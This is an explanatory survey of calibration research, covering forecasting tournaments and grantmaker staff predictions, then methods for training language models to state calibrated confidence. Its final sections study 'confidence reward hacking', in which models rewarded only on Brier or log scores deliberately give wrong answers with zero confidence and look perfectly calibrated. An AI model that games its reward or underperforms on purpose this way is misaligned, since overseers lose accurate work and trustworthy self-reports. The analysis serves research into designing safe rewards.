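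Part of the first-year gain came from effort. Trained forecasters made more forecasts per question, and those who made more forecasts scored better. Since the Project scored each forecaster's current probability every day, someone who updated promptly after news would do better than someone equally skilled who didn't.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used base rates were more accurate, while the political principles showed no benefit. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, so the base-rate forecasts may have been more accurate only because base rates were easier to find for easier questions.

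Brier scores can improve without better calibration. In the first year, the Project randomly assigned a third group to "scenario training", which taught people to challenge their assumptions and consider best and worst cases. This group's Brier scores were 11% better than those of untrained forecasters, about the same gain as from probability training. But Moore and colleagues report that scenario training had no effect on calibration or overconfidence, so its benefit probably came from better discrimination.

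### What training did to overconfidence

To measure confidence, Moore and colleagues took the probability that each forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely. It averaged 65.4%, and these outcomes happened 63.3% of the time, so overconfidence was 2.1 points. (The paper's abstract gives 3%.) The four randomized groups differed as follows:

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
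|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training cut overconfidence by half among people working alone. About two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. The reduction within teams was almost as large but not statistically significant. Teamwork helped mainly by making forecasts more accurate.

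The effect of training lasted the whole forecasting year, much longer than most laboratory experiments could test. It also extended to questions on many subjects that the training had not covered. However, forecasters received scores throughout the year, which Moore and colleagues suggest may have helped preserve the benefit. It might fade faster in people who get no feedback.

Forecasters in all the groups were still overconfident when they claimed certainty. They gave an outcome a 100% chance in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those outcomes happened only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time. The Brier score does little to discourage false certainty. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is right 84% of the time has an average penalty of 0.160 if they say 100% and 0.134 if they say 84%. The log score would be a much stronger deterrent, because its penalty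 is infinite when an outcome given a 100% chance doesn't happen.

The large number of forecasts makes the overall figure look more precise than it is. Many people forecast the same events, and a surprising election result could make most of them wrong at once. If everyone had favored the same outcome on each of the 344 questions, the standard error of their accuracy would have been 2.6 points, more than the measured overconfidence. Forecasters did disagree, so the true uncertainty is smaller, but another set of questions could easily have shown no overconfidence or twice as much. The comparison between trained and untrained people is more reliable because both groups forecast questions from the same list.

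### Predictions by a grantmaker's staff

Staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder that worked with Greenberg on calibration software, make forecasts as part of their work rather than in a contest. When they write the case for a grant, they may include predictions, such as a 70% chance that an organization will have staff in two more European countries by a given date. They later mark each prediction true or false, and a dashboard shows them their calibration.

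Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analyzed the 743 predictions that staff had marked by then. Calibration was reasonably good, except that events given more than 90% happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight predictions were in that range, so the size of the error is very uncertain. The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

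By Murphy's formula, most of the room for improvement is in discrimination rather than calibration. About 51% of the predictions came true, so the base-rate part of the score is 0.25. Subtracting the discrimination part, which Prieto reports as 0.037, gives about 0.213, the score with perfect calibration. The actual score was 0.217, so miscalibration added only about 0.004. Staff make most predictions in seconds or minutes, and Prieto relays a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but need to gather information to improve discrimination.

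Several biases could make this record look better or worse than it should. The person who made a prediction usually decides whether it came true, and may judge unclear cases in their own favor. Staff also choose what to predict, which may explain why their long-range predictions were about as accurate as their short-range ones. By March 2022, 1,345 predictions had come due or already had a verdict, but staff had marked only 55% of them true or false. Most of the others were overdue, often because staff wait until a grant comes up for renewal, and some were too vague to judge.

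Some predictions were also about the staff's own decisions, such as an 80% chance that they would want to renew a grant. The person making such a prediction can help make it true. The dashboards are a form of calibration feedback, but Prieto doesn't compare predictions before and after staff began using them, or staff who used them with staff who didn't, so the record doesn't show why calibration was fairly good.

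### Why calibration is better in the field

Answering similar questions again and again may help explain why people in the field are well calibrated, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. Weather forecasters consider the chance of rain every day and soon learn the outcome, so they can easily check how often it rains when they say "70%". The tournament forecasters were also well calibrated, though their questions ranged from papal elections to nuclear tests. The Warsaw bridge players faced the same kind of question 27 times in a tournament and were poorly calibrated. They rarely put numbers on their chances outside the study, so they may have seen many outcomes without having a record of probabilities to compare them with.

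Knowing base rates also makes calibration easier, since a forecaster can be calibrated by always stating the base rate, as Ada did. That strategy can't fully explain the tournament results, because forecasters used the full range of probabilities and their accuracy generally rose with their confidence. They also did fairly well without training in base rates, as untrained people working alone were overconfident by only 4.3 points.

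The tournament forecasters were also unusual in that 63% had a master's degree or doctorate, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts for little money. Moore and colleagues doubt that age or education explains much, because both were only weakly related to performance within the group. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not much better calibrated either. Random assignment made the trained and untrained groups similar, but everyone in both had volunteered for a long forecasting contest, so the study can't show how less interested members of the general public would have done.

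Tournament forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first, although the people who returned were presumably among the most enthusiastic. *Developing expert political judgment* likewise found that experience from earlier years did not significantly improve Brier scores. Practice could still matter for weather forecasters, because they make many more forecasts over a career.

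Scores could have helped in two ways, by giving forecasters feedback and by giving them a reason to be careful. Feedback is unlikely to explain most of the good calibration, because forecasters were already well calibrated in the first month of the first year, when their average confidence was 59% and their accuracy was 57%. They received no scores until ten questions had closed. The incentive is harder to rule out, since forecasters knew from the beginning that the Project would score and rank them.

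Moore and colleagues contrast their results with Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, who had no such incentive or regular feedback and were overconfident by an average of 12 points. But those experts were overconfident by only about 3 points on short-term questions outside their fields. IARPA's questions were also mostly short-term, and few of the volunteers were specialists. The choice of questions and people could therefore explain much of the difference, even if scores had no effect.

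A tournament could test the two effects separately by randomly dividing its forecasters into three groups. The first would see their scores throughout the year, the second would know that the organizers were keeping scores but see them only at the end, and the third would forecast without expecting any scores.

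## Training models to state confidence in answers already given

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and rewarding them only for correct answers encourages confident guessing. One remedy is to keep a model's answer fixed and train only the confidence it states. On questions like those used in training, this has cut ECE from above 0.3 to below 0.05 with little change in accuracy. The improvement is usually smaller on new subjects, and on one new set of questions ECE did not improve. Unlike most people given calibration feedback, the models also became better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

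### Overconfidence after ordinary training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually put it through preference training. People compare pairs of replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated replies more likely. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that standard reward models give higher ratings to replies that state high confidence, as *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) explains. Training on those ratings teaches a model to sound sure whether or not it is right. Leng and colleagues proposed two ways of correcting the ratings, but when Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both on trivia questions, ECE was still 0.33 and 0.36.

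MIT EECS points out in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that when training rewards only correctness, a lucky guess earns as much as a carefully reasoned answer, so a model learns to answer everything confidently. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) likewise expect a model trained this way to be overconfident, because the reward measures accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule.

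In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and found them better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts across six datasets. Developers often train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, so such rewards don't always make a model's calibration worse overall. The written working may help, since a model that has tried several routes to an answer has more to base its confidence on.

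The size of the error also depends on how researchers ask. Before any calibration training, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, had an ECE of 0.28 on trivia questions in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' tests, but 0.19 on questions from the same dataset in *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Other small open models had errors between 0.32 and 0.53 in these two studies. Most of the models date from 2024, so their errors are a poor guide to those of the leading models of late 2026, which are much larger.

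### Released models trained for calibration

At least one company says it trained a commercial model specifically for calibration. In September 2026 the startup TypeSafe released Jev, which chooses among predefined answers and gives a probability for each, but can't write text. Its founder, Almeida, calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026). TypeSafe has not published the method, as Antunes and colleagues note, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward is a proper scoring rule.

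Two open models with a similar interface have published rewards. According to Antunes and colleagues, Convai Innovations trained its model Laya with a strictly proper score, and Anthony Maio trained eve-rlcd with a reward that has the same average effect as a Brier score. Both models choose among fixed options, so they offer little evidence about chatbots that write their own answers.

### Rewarding only the confidence

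In Rewarding Doubt, a method by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, the model states its confidence separately from its answer. The model first answers a training question, and a program checks the answer by comparing its words with those of the accepted answers. The answer then becomes part of the prompt, and the model rates its confidence with a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right). The program divides this number by ten and calculates the log score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then makes the model more likely to write numbers that get high scores.

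To avoid infinite penalties, Bani-Harouni and colleagues treat 0 as 0.001 and 10 as 0.999, then normalize the scores to run from −1 to 1. A reply in the wrong format earns −3. If the normalization is a simple linear stretch, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

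PPO compares each reward with the model's expected reward, so a wrong answer given with confidence 9 can still make the model less likely to give a 9, even though the reward is positive. Moving from 9 to 10 gains 0.03 if the answer is right and loses 1.33 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above about 98%. A model with a 96% chance of being right should therefore give 9, even though 10 is closer to 96%. This happens because the log score is combined with a coarse scale. Under the Brier score, the nearest available number always gives the best expected reward.

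The main experiments used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with open answers:

| Model | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
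| Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

Calibration improved in every model, although the Qwen models still had substantial errors. The method also worked when Llama 3 had to list several answers to one question and rate its confidence in each. On QAMPARI, a dataset of such questions, ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 and AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.695, while accuracy fell from 25.5% to 24.8%.

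The rise in AUROC is the clearest difference from the experiments on people. Stone and Opel's students mostly learned to avoid extreme numbers, which did not help them tell which answers were right. Some of the models' gain may come from using more of the scale. Before training, Llama 3's confidence ratings were mostly 8 or above, which produces many ties and holds AUROC down. But ratings spread out at random would still give an AUROC of 0.5.

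Before this training, Llama 3 evidently had useful information about its own errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues asked it each question ten times and used the agreement among its replies as a confidence score, AUROC was 0.821. A probe, a small separate program trained to read the model's internal activity, reached 0.817. Rewarding Doubt did slightly better than either, and the trained model has to write only a few extra tokens.

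### Rating each sentence of a long text

One number is not much help for a biography in which some sentences are true and others are invented. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with reference documents and gives it a factuality score f, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. If c is the stated confidence on the same scale, the reward for that sentence is proportional to

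1 + [f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)]/R

where R is a constant that sets the scale. When f is 1 or 0, the bracket is the ordinary log score. When it is 0.7, the best confidence is also 0.7. If the model cannot predict the factuality score exactly, it does best by stating the average score it should expect. The reward for a whole text is the average over its sentences, and smaller rewards for matters such as format and informativeness help preserve the quality of the writing.

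Zhang and colleagues first trained each model to imitate texts with fact-checked confidence scores. They then compared another round of imitation with GRPO, using the reward above, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Both replies in a pair contained the same sentences, but the better one had the fact-checked scores and the worse one had random wrong scores, so wording gave neither reply an advantage.

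To compare the methods fairly, they had each version of Llama 3 rate sentences that the original model had already written. The table gives ECE, adapted for partly correct statements, followed by the rank correlation between confidence and factuality. A rank correlation of 1 means that sorting the sentences by confidence also sorts them by factuality, and 0 means that the order is uninformative.

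| Training | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 / 0.09 | 0.241 / 0.01 | 0.237 / 0.05 |
| Imitation only | 0.152 / 0.51 | 0.258 / 0.56 | 0.259 / 0.53 |
| GRPO with log score | 0.025 / 0.57 | 0.042 / 0.65 | 0.062 / 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.050 / 0.60 | 0.073 / 0.66 | 0.017 / 0.63 |

All the training used WildHallu, which covers subjects that people had asked chatbots about. On its test questions, the untrained model had fairly good calibration but almost no discrimination. Imitation greatly improved discrimination but made calibration worse on all three datasets. GRPO and DPO improved both.

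Imitation may fail because it trains a model to predict individual scores. Suppose the fact-checker gives 10 to six of ten similar sentences and 0 to the other four. A model that imitates these scores learns to give "10" a 60% probability and "0" a 40% probability. Zhang and colleagues always took the most probable number, so this model would output 10 every time. Under the log-score reward, the best number is 6. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also tried a supervised loss that treats confidence as a quantity, and it brought no improvement.

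Zhang and colleagues also found that the log score worked better than a reward based on squared error. Both are proper in this setting, so the difference must come from how strongly they penalize different errors. Training did not require an expensive fact-checker. In GRPO, a copy of the model judged the sentences using the reference documents. DPO did slightly worse with a model's own judgments than with those of the larger GPT-4o.

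### Training directly on a Brier score

Reinforcement learning tries out one stated confidence at a time. Li and colleagues' method, ConfTuner, instead uses the probabilities that the model gives to all possible confidences. Before a language model writes a number, it calculates a probability for each one it might write. Let wᵢ be its probability of writing i%, and let y be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. ConfTuner adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average Brier penalty over all 101 numbers:

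Loss = Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has a 0.7 probability of writing 90% and a 0.3 probability of writing 50%. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642. Training reduces the loss by shifting probability from 90% toward 50% and, more slowly at first, toward lower numbers that the model rarely writes.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is Σ wᵢ (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p), where wᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i. This is the expected Brier score, averaged over the numbers the model might write. It is smallest when the model always writes the number closest to p, and Li and colleagues prove that the loss is a proper scoring rule in this sense. Their proof does not guarantee that training will reach this minimum.

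Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with SaySelf, an earlier method by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) that also teaches a model to explain its uncertainty in words. SaySelf starts with supervised training, using confidence levels based on how consistently a model answers the same question, and then applies reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. Both methods were trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require several reasoning steps, and tested on it and four datasets not used in training. Those four covered trivia, school mathematics, questions that require several implicit steps, and questions that invite common misconceptions.

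| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after SaySelf | ECE after ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.480 | 0.336 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unseen datasets | 0.226 | 0.228 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.421 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unseen datasets | 0.315 | 0.292 | 0.254 |
| Ministral 8B, HotpotQA | 0.677 | 0.554 | 0.103 |
| Ministral 8B, unseen datasets | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.210 |

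ConfTuner had the lower error in every row, and Li and colleagues report that it also had higher AUROC, by up to 14.4% over the best other method. But they retrained SaySelf themselves, and its creators might have gotten better results from it. The two methods also differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that direct training is better than reinforcement learning.

### When direct supervision is enough

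In theory, reinforcement learning with a Brier reward and training directly on the Brier score can push a model in exactly the same direction. Suppose the model writes a confidence i with probability wᵢ and receives a reward rᵢ = −(y − i/100)². The simplest reinforcement-learning algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction rᵢ∇ln wᵢ, where ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights. Averaged over the confidences that the model might write, this is

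Σ wᵢ rᵢ ∇ln wᵢ = Σ rᵢ ∇wᵢ = −∇Loss

because wᵢ∇ln wᵢ equals ∇wᵢ. The average step is therefore the step that ConfTuner takes. Antunes and colleagues give a closely related result for models that choose among options. If such a model picks an option at random according to its probabilities and earns 1 or 0 for being right or wrong, minus the probability it gave that option, the average step is half the one that reduces the Brier score directly.

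Direct training removes the noise that comes from trying one number at a time. In the example above, reinforcement learning would apply a penalty of 0.81 on some attempts and 0.25 on others, while ConfTuner includes both in every step. Neither method removes the noise in the outcomes. PPO and GRPO also modify the basic algorithm, so in practice their updates do not exactly match those of direct training.

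The shortcut works when the trainer can calculate how every possible choice would have scored. The trainer can do this for confidence in a fixed answer, because checking the answer once is enough to score all 101 numbers. The shortcut fails when the trainer sees only the result of the choice the model made. Antunes and colleagues give the example of sending a court document to one department. If that department was wrong, the result does not show which one was right. Reinforcement learning is also useful when a model writes out its reasoning before stating a confidence, because a trainer cannot average over every text the model might have written.

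Experiments have not settled whether supervised training or reinforcement learning works better. Zhang and colleagues got much better calibration from reinforcement learning than from imitation. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the reverse after training Qwen3-4B on seven tasks and on evaluating its own answers. With the same data, supervised training gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.135 and 0.809 for GRPO. DPO had the lowest AUROC, at 0.785. The results depend on what the supervised examples contain and what is rewarded, so the categories "supervised" and "reinforcement" are too broad to predict which will work better.

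Supervised training can also lower accuracy if it teaches a model to copy unfamiliar answers. In *Know When You're Wrong*, training on the original solutions to school mathematics problems reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on solutions the model wrote itself raised it to 94.6%.

### New subjects and formats

Calibration training carries over to new questions, but usually loses some of its effect. ConfTuner cut Llama 3.1's ECE by 92% on HotpotQA and by 45% on the unseen datasets. The reductions were 85% and 45% for Ministral, and 33% and 19% for Qwen. These averages combine very different results. Llama's ECE on trivia questions fell from 0.190 to 0.039, but Qwen's ECE on school mathematics hardly changed, from 0.131 to 0.130.

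Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 on trivia and tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about medicine (MedQA) and one about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA):

| Test | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.508 → 0.665 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.543 → 0.639 | 68.6% → 71.6% |

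Discrimination improved on both tests, so the model had learned something about recognizing its own errors that applied beyond trivia. Its discrimination was still much worse than on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.859.

The trained model must have been underconfident on some of the CommonsenseQA questions. At 71.6% accuracy, a model that claimed certainty every time would have an ECE of 0.284, and the measured ECE was larger. Training may have lowered the model's confidence too much for these questions, much as the Canadian intelligence analysts became more underconfident on true-or-false questions after their course. The probe transferred even less well. It had the lowest ECE on TriviaQA, at 0.019, but on MedQA its ECE was 0.210 and its AUROC about 0.55, and on CommonsenseQA they were 0.482 and about 0.54.

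LoVeC generalized better to Bios and PopQA, two datasets it was not trained on. With GRPO, ECE fell from 0.241 to 0.042 on Bios and from 0.237 to 0.062 on PopQA. Like WildHallu, both datasets contain prompts for factual descriptions of people or other subjects, so this was a fairly easy test of generalization. Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on the short questions in TriviaQA and report that the results approached those of Rewarding Doubt, which was trained on that dataset.

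Models also keep some of the gain when they express confidence in a different way. Li and colleagues trained models to state percentages and then asked them to say "high", "medium" or "low". AUROC was slightly lower than with percentages but still higher than with the other methods. Bani-Harouni and colleagues took a model trained to give one answer and asked it to list several. Its ECE was 0.178, much better than the untrained model's 0.532 but worse than the 0.106 of a model trained on lists.

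### Can unrewarded answers still change?

Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence can ruin its answers if the reward also trains the answers, because the model can earn a high reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, a model rewarded only with a Brier or log score ended with an accuracy of about zero on hard mathematics problems. Rewarding Doubt avoids this incentive by treating the answer as part of the question. The reward then makes "0" more likely after an obviously wrong answer, but it does not make the answer itself more likely.

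ConfTuner's loss likewise scores only the confidence number. LoVeC with GRPO treats each sentence and its confidence as a single action, so it can also change what the model writes. But Zhang and colleagues found that the length and factual accuracy of the texts stayed about the same, and they saw no sign that the models were exploiting the reward.

Removing the incentive to answer badly does not guarantee that the answers stay the same. A model uses the same weights to answer and to state its confidence, so training its confidence can also change its answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues saw no notable change in accuracy, though Llama 3.1 lost 1.6 points and Gemma 2 gained 1.4. These changes are small and go in opposite directions, so they look more like a side effect of training than the result of a model learning to answer badly on purpose.

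Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, provide clearer evidence of such side effects. They stopped four reasoning models partway through competition mathematics problems and trained each to predict its confidence in the answer it would have given at that point. They took the training targets from the probabilities each model gave to its own answer and did not check whether the answer was right, so the method did not use a scoring rule for correctness. The loss covered only the confidence numbers, not the reasoning.

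The models nevertheless began to reason more briefly, even though nobody asked them to state their confidence during the tests. Across five sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, their reasoning became 10% to 19% shorter on average, and average accuracy changed by no more than about one point. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the confidence targets at random, the reasoning shortened less or not at all, so the effect depended on what the models learned about confidence and not just on the extra training. The shorter reasoning was useful here, but the method does not ensure that its side effects will always be useful.

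A developer who needs the answers to stay unchanged can have the original model write them and use a trained copy only to rate them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having their trained models rate sentences written by the original Llama 3. On WildHallu, the version trained with GRPO had an ECE of 0.025.

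## Rewards that lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose

A scoring rule that is proper for confidence can still be a bad reward when the model also chooses the answer. A wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score, so a model may get a higher reward by giving up on a hard question than by trying to solve it. Tan, Lin and colleagues, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. In their experiments, some rewards that gave credit for correct answers still led models to give up on questions they could have answered. Giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the ordinary Brier score removes the incentive to fail, but it can't correct for a faulty grader.

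### When failing pays better than trying

Suppose a model answers a question with probability p of being right, and honestly reports p. Its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so if the reward is only the negative Brier score, its expected reward is −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of zero both when p is 1 and when p is 0. The model can therefore earn the maximum reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence, which on a hard problem is much easier than finding an answer it is certain is right.

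Adding 1 for a right answer changes the expected reward to p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model always does best by trying to answer correctly. But this result depends on the weight of the Brier score. If a developer doubles the weight in the hope of better calibration, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, while a nonsense answer given with 0% confidence gets zero. If the developer adds an unweighted log score instead, the expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65.

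Here is what a model earns under each reward if it has a 30% chance of being right and says so:

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Average | Giving up pays more when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | never |
| Brier alone | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.21 | anything below 1 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | never |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.12 | below 0.50 |
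| Correctness plus log | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.31 | below 0.65 |

Under the Brier score alone, a right answer at 30% confidence earns less than a wrong answer at the same confidence. Under the doubled Brier reward, that right answer earns 0.02, barely more than the zero for nonsense. GRPO compares replies to the same question, so a reply of "Unknown" at 0% confidence, which earns zero, would score above the average of −0.12, and training would make it more likely.

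If the Brier score has weight k, giving up has a higher expected reward than trying to answer correctly whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. That threshold is 20% for a weight of 1.25 and 90% for a weight of 10. Some developers may want such a threshold, because a wrong guess can do more harm than no answer. Tan and colleagues show how to design rewards that encourage a model to abstain when its confidence is low.

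### The conditions for a safe reward

Damani and colleagues proved two properties of a reward equal to correctness minus the Brier score. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

Their proof extends to other proper rules. Suppose a right answer earns λ points, and the model also pays a penalty S that depends on its confidence q and on the outcome. The reward never pays for failure as long as

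S(q, right) − S(q, wrong) ≤ λ for every q

In other words, a right answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong answer given with the same confidence. For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough. For the log score, the left side is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed correctness reward is large enough.

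To see why this condition works, suppose an honest model becomes slightly more likely to be right but keeps its stated confidence the same. Each answer that goes from wrong to right changes the reward by the difference between what right and wrong answers earn at that confidence. Adjusting the confidence then adds almost nothing, because the old confidence was already the best one for almost the same chance of being right. The expected reward therefore rises with p wherever right answers earn more than wrong ones at the same confidence. Under the doubled Brier reward, the difference is 4q − 1, which is negative when q is below 25%, so the expected reward falls as p goes from 0 to 25%, then rises, returning to zero at p = 50%.

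Tan and colleagues generalized the theorem to rewards in which the payment for a right answer can itself depend on confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If both are smooth, the reward is safe exactly when it meets three conditions:

- c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0 at every c, where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g.
- f never falls as confidence rises, and g never rises.
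- f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches zero.

The first condition means that a model with a chance c of being right gains nothing on average by moving its stated confidence slightly away from c. The second ensures that reporting c earns the highest average reward rather than the lowest. It also means that the difference between f and g can only grow as confidence rises, so it is enough to compare them at 0% confidence. The doubled Brier reward fails this comparison because a right answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

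Correctness-only training meets all three conditions, but only weakly. It never rewards failure, but it gives the same reward for every stated confidence. If f rises strictly with confidence, honest confidence and full effort get a strictly higher reward than the alternatives.

### Deriving the same rewards from a threshold for answering

The same family of rewards follows from a rule for when a model should answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that tests that count only accuracy encourage unwarranted guessing. On such tests, "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

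Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 60% chance expects to lose 0.6 and should abstain.

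Training on this rule directly did not work well. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. They chose a random threshold for each problem, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold. It also abstained too much at a threshold of zero, where wrong guesses carry no penalty.

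A single fixed threshold teaches a model too little about confidence, because the model only learns whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When they later asked it for confidences, its ECE was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model trained only for correctness.

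Wu and colleagues got around both problems by having the model state a confidence c and scoring it at every threshold at once. The model counts as answering at thresholds up to c and as abstaining at higher ones. If threshold t has weight w(t), the total reward is

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong answer

Weights of 2(1 − t), which are smaller at high thresholds, give f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². This is the correctness-minus-Brier reward. Wu and colleagues derived it by rescaling the points at each threshold so that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, then averaging over all thresholds equally. Equal weights with the original points give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid because it resembles half the correctness-minus-Brier reward at low confidence and the log score at high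 confidence.

The derivation also shows why these rewards are safe. At each threshold t, an honest model expects the larger of zero and (p − t)/(1 − t). Neither falls when p rises, so the weighted total across thresholds can't fall either. For correctness minus Brier, that total is the integral of 2(p − t) from 0 to p, which is again p². Tan and colleagues proved that every safe reward has this form, except that it may add one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, as long as the constant for right answers is at least as large.

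### Experiments with rewards that pay for failure

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the reward was applied to the whole reply in training. They prompted the model to maximize its score but did not tell it that failing on purpose could help. They scored about 256,000 replies in each training run.

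They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and two sets of questions about supplied documents. In HotpotQA, the model always received the two documents it needed, along with irrelevant ones. In HotpotQA-Modified, the easy questions kept both of the needed documents, the medium ones kept one and the hard ones kept neither, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. The table shows accuracy after training:

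| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| Log alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus log | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log | 31% | 43% | 63% | 21% | 65% |
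| Correctness minus Brier | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 32% | 29% | 61% | 19% | 64% |

The models rewarded only on their stated confidence learned to answer almost every question wrongly, yet their calibration looked excellent. After training on the Brier score alone, the BigMath model had an accuracy of 0.01% and an ECE of 0.005. That small error arose because the researchers converted a stated confidence of 0 to about 0.5%.

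A model that already answers well can collapse in the same way. Damani and colleagues took a model that they had trained for correctness, which was 63% accurate, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the further training only to the confidence and the analysis before it, accuracy stayed at 62%.

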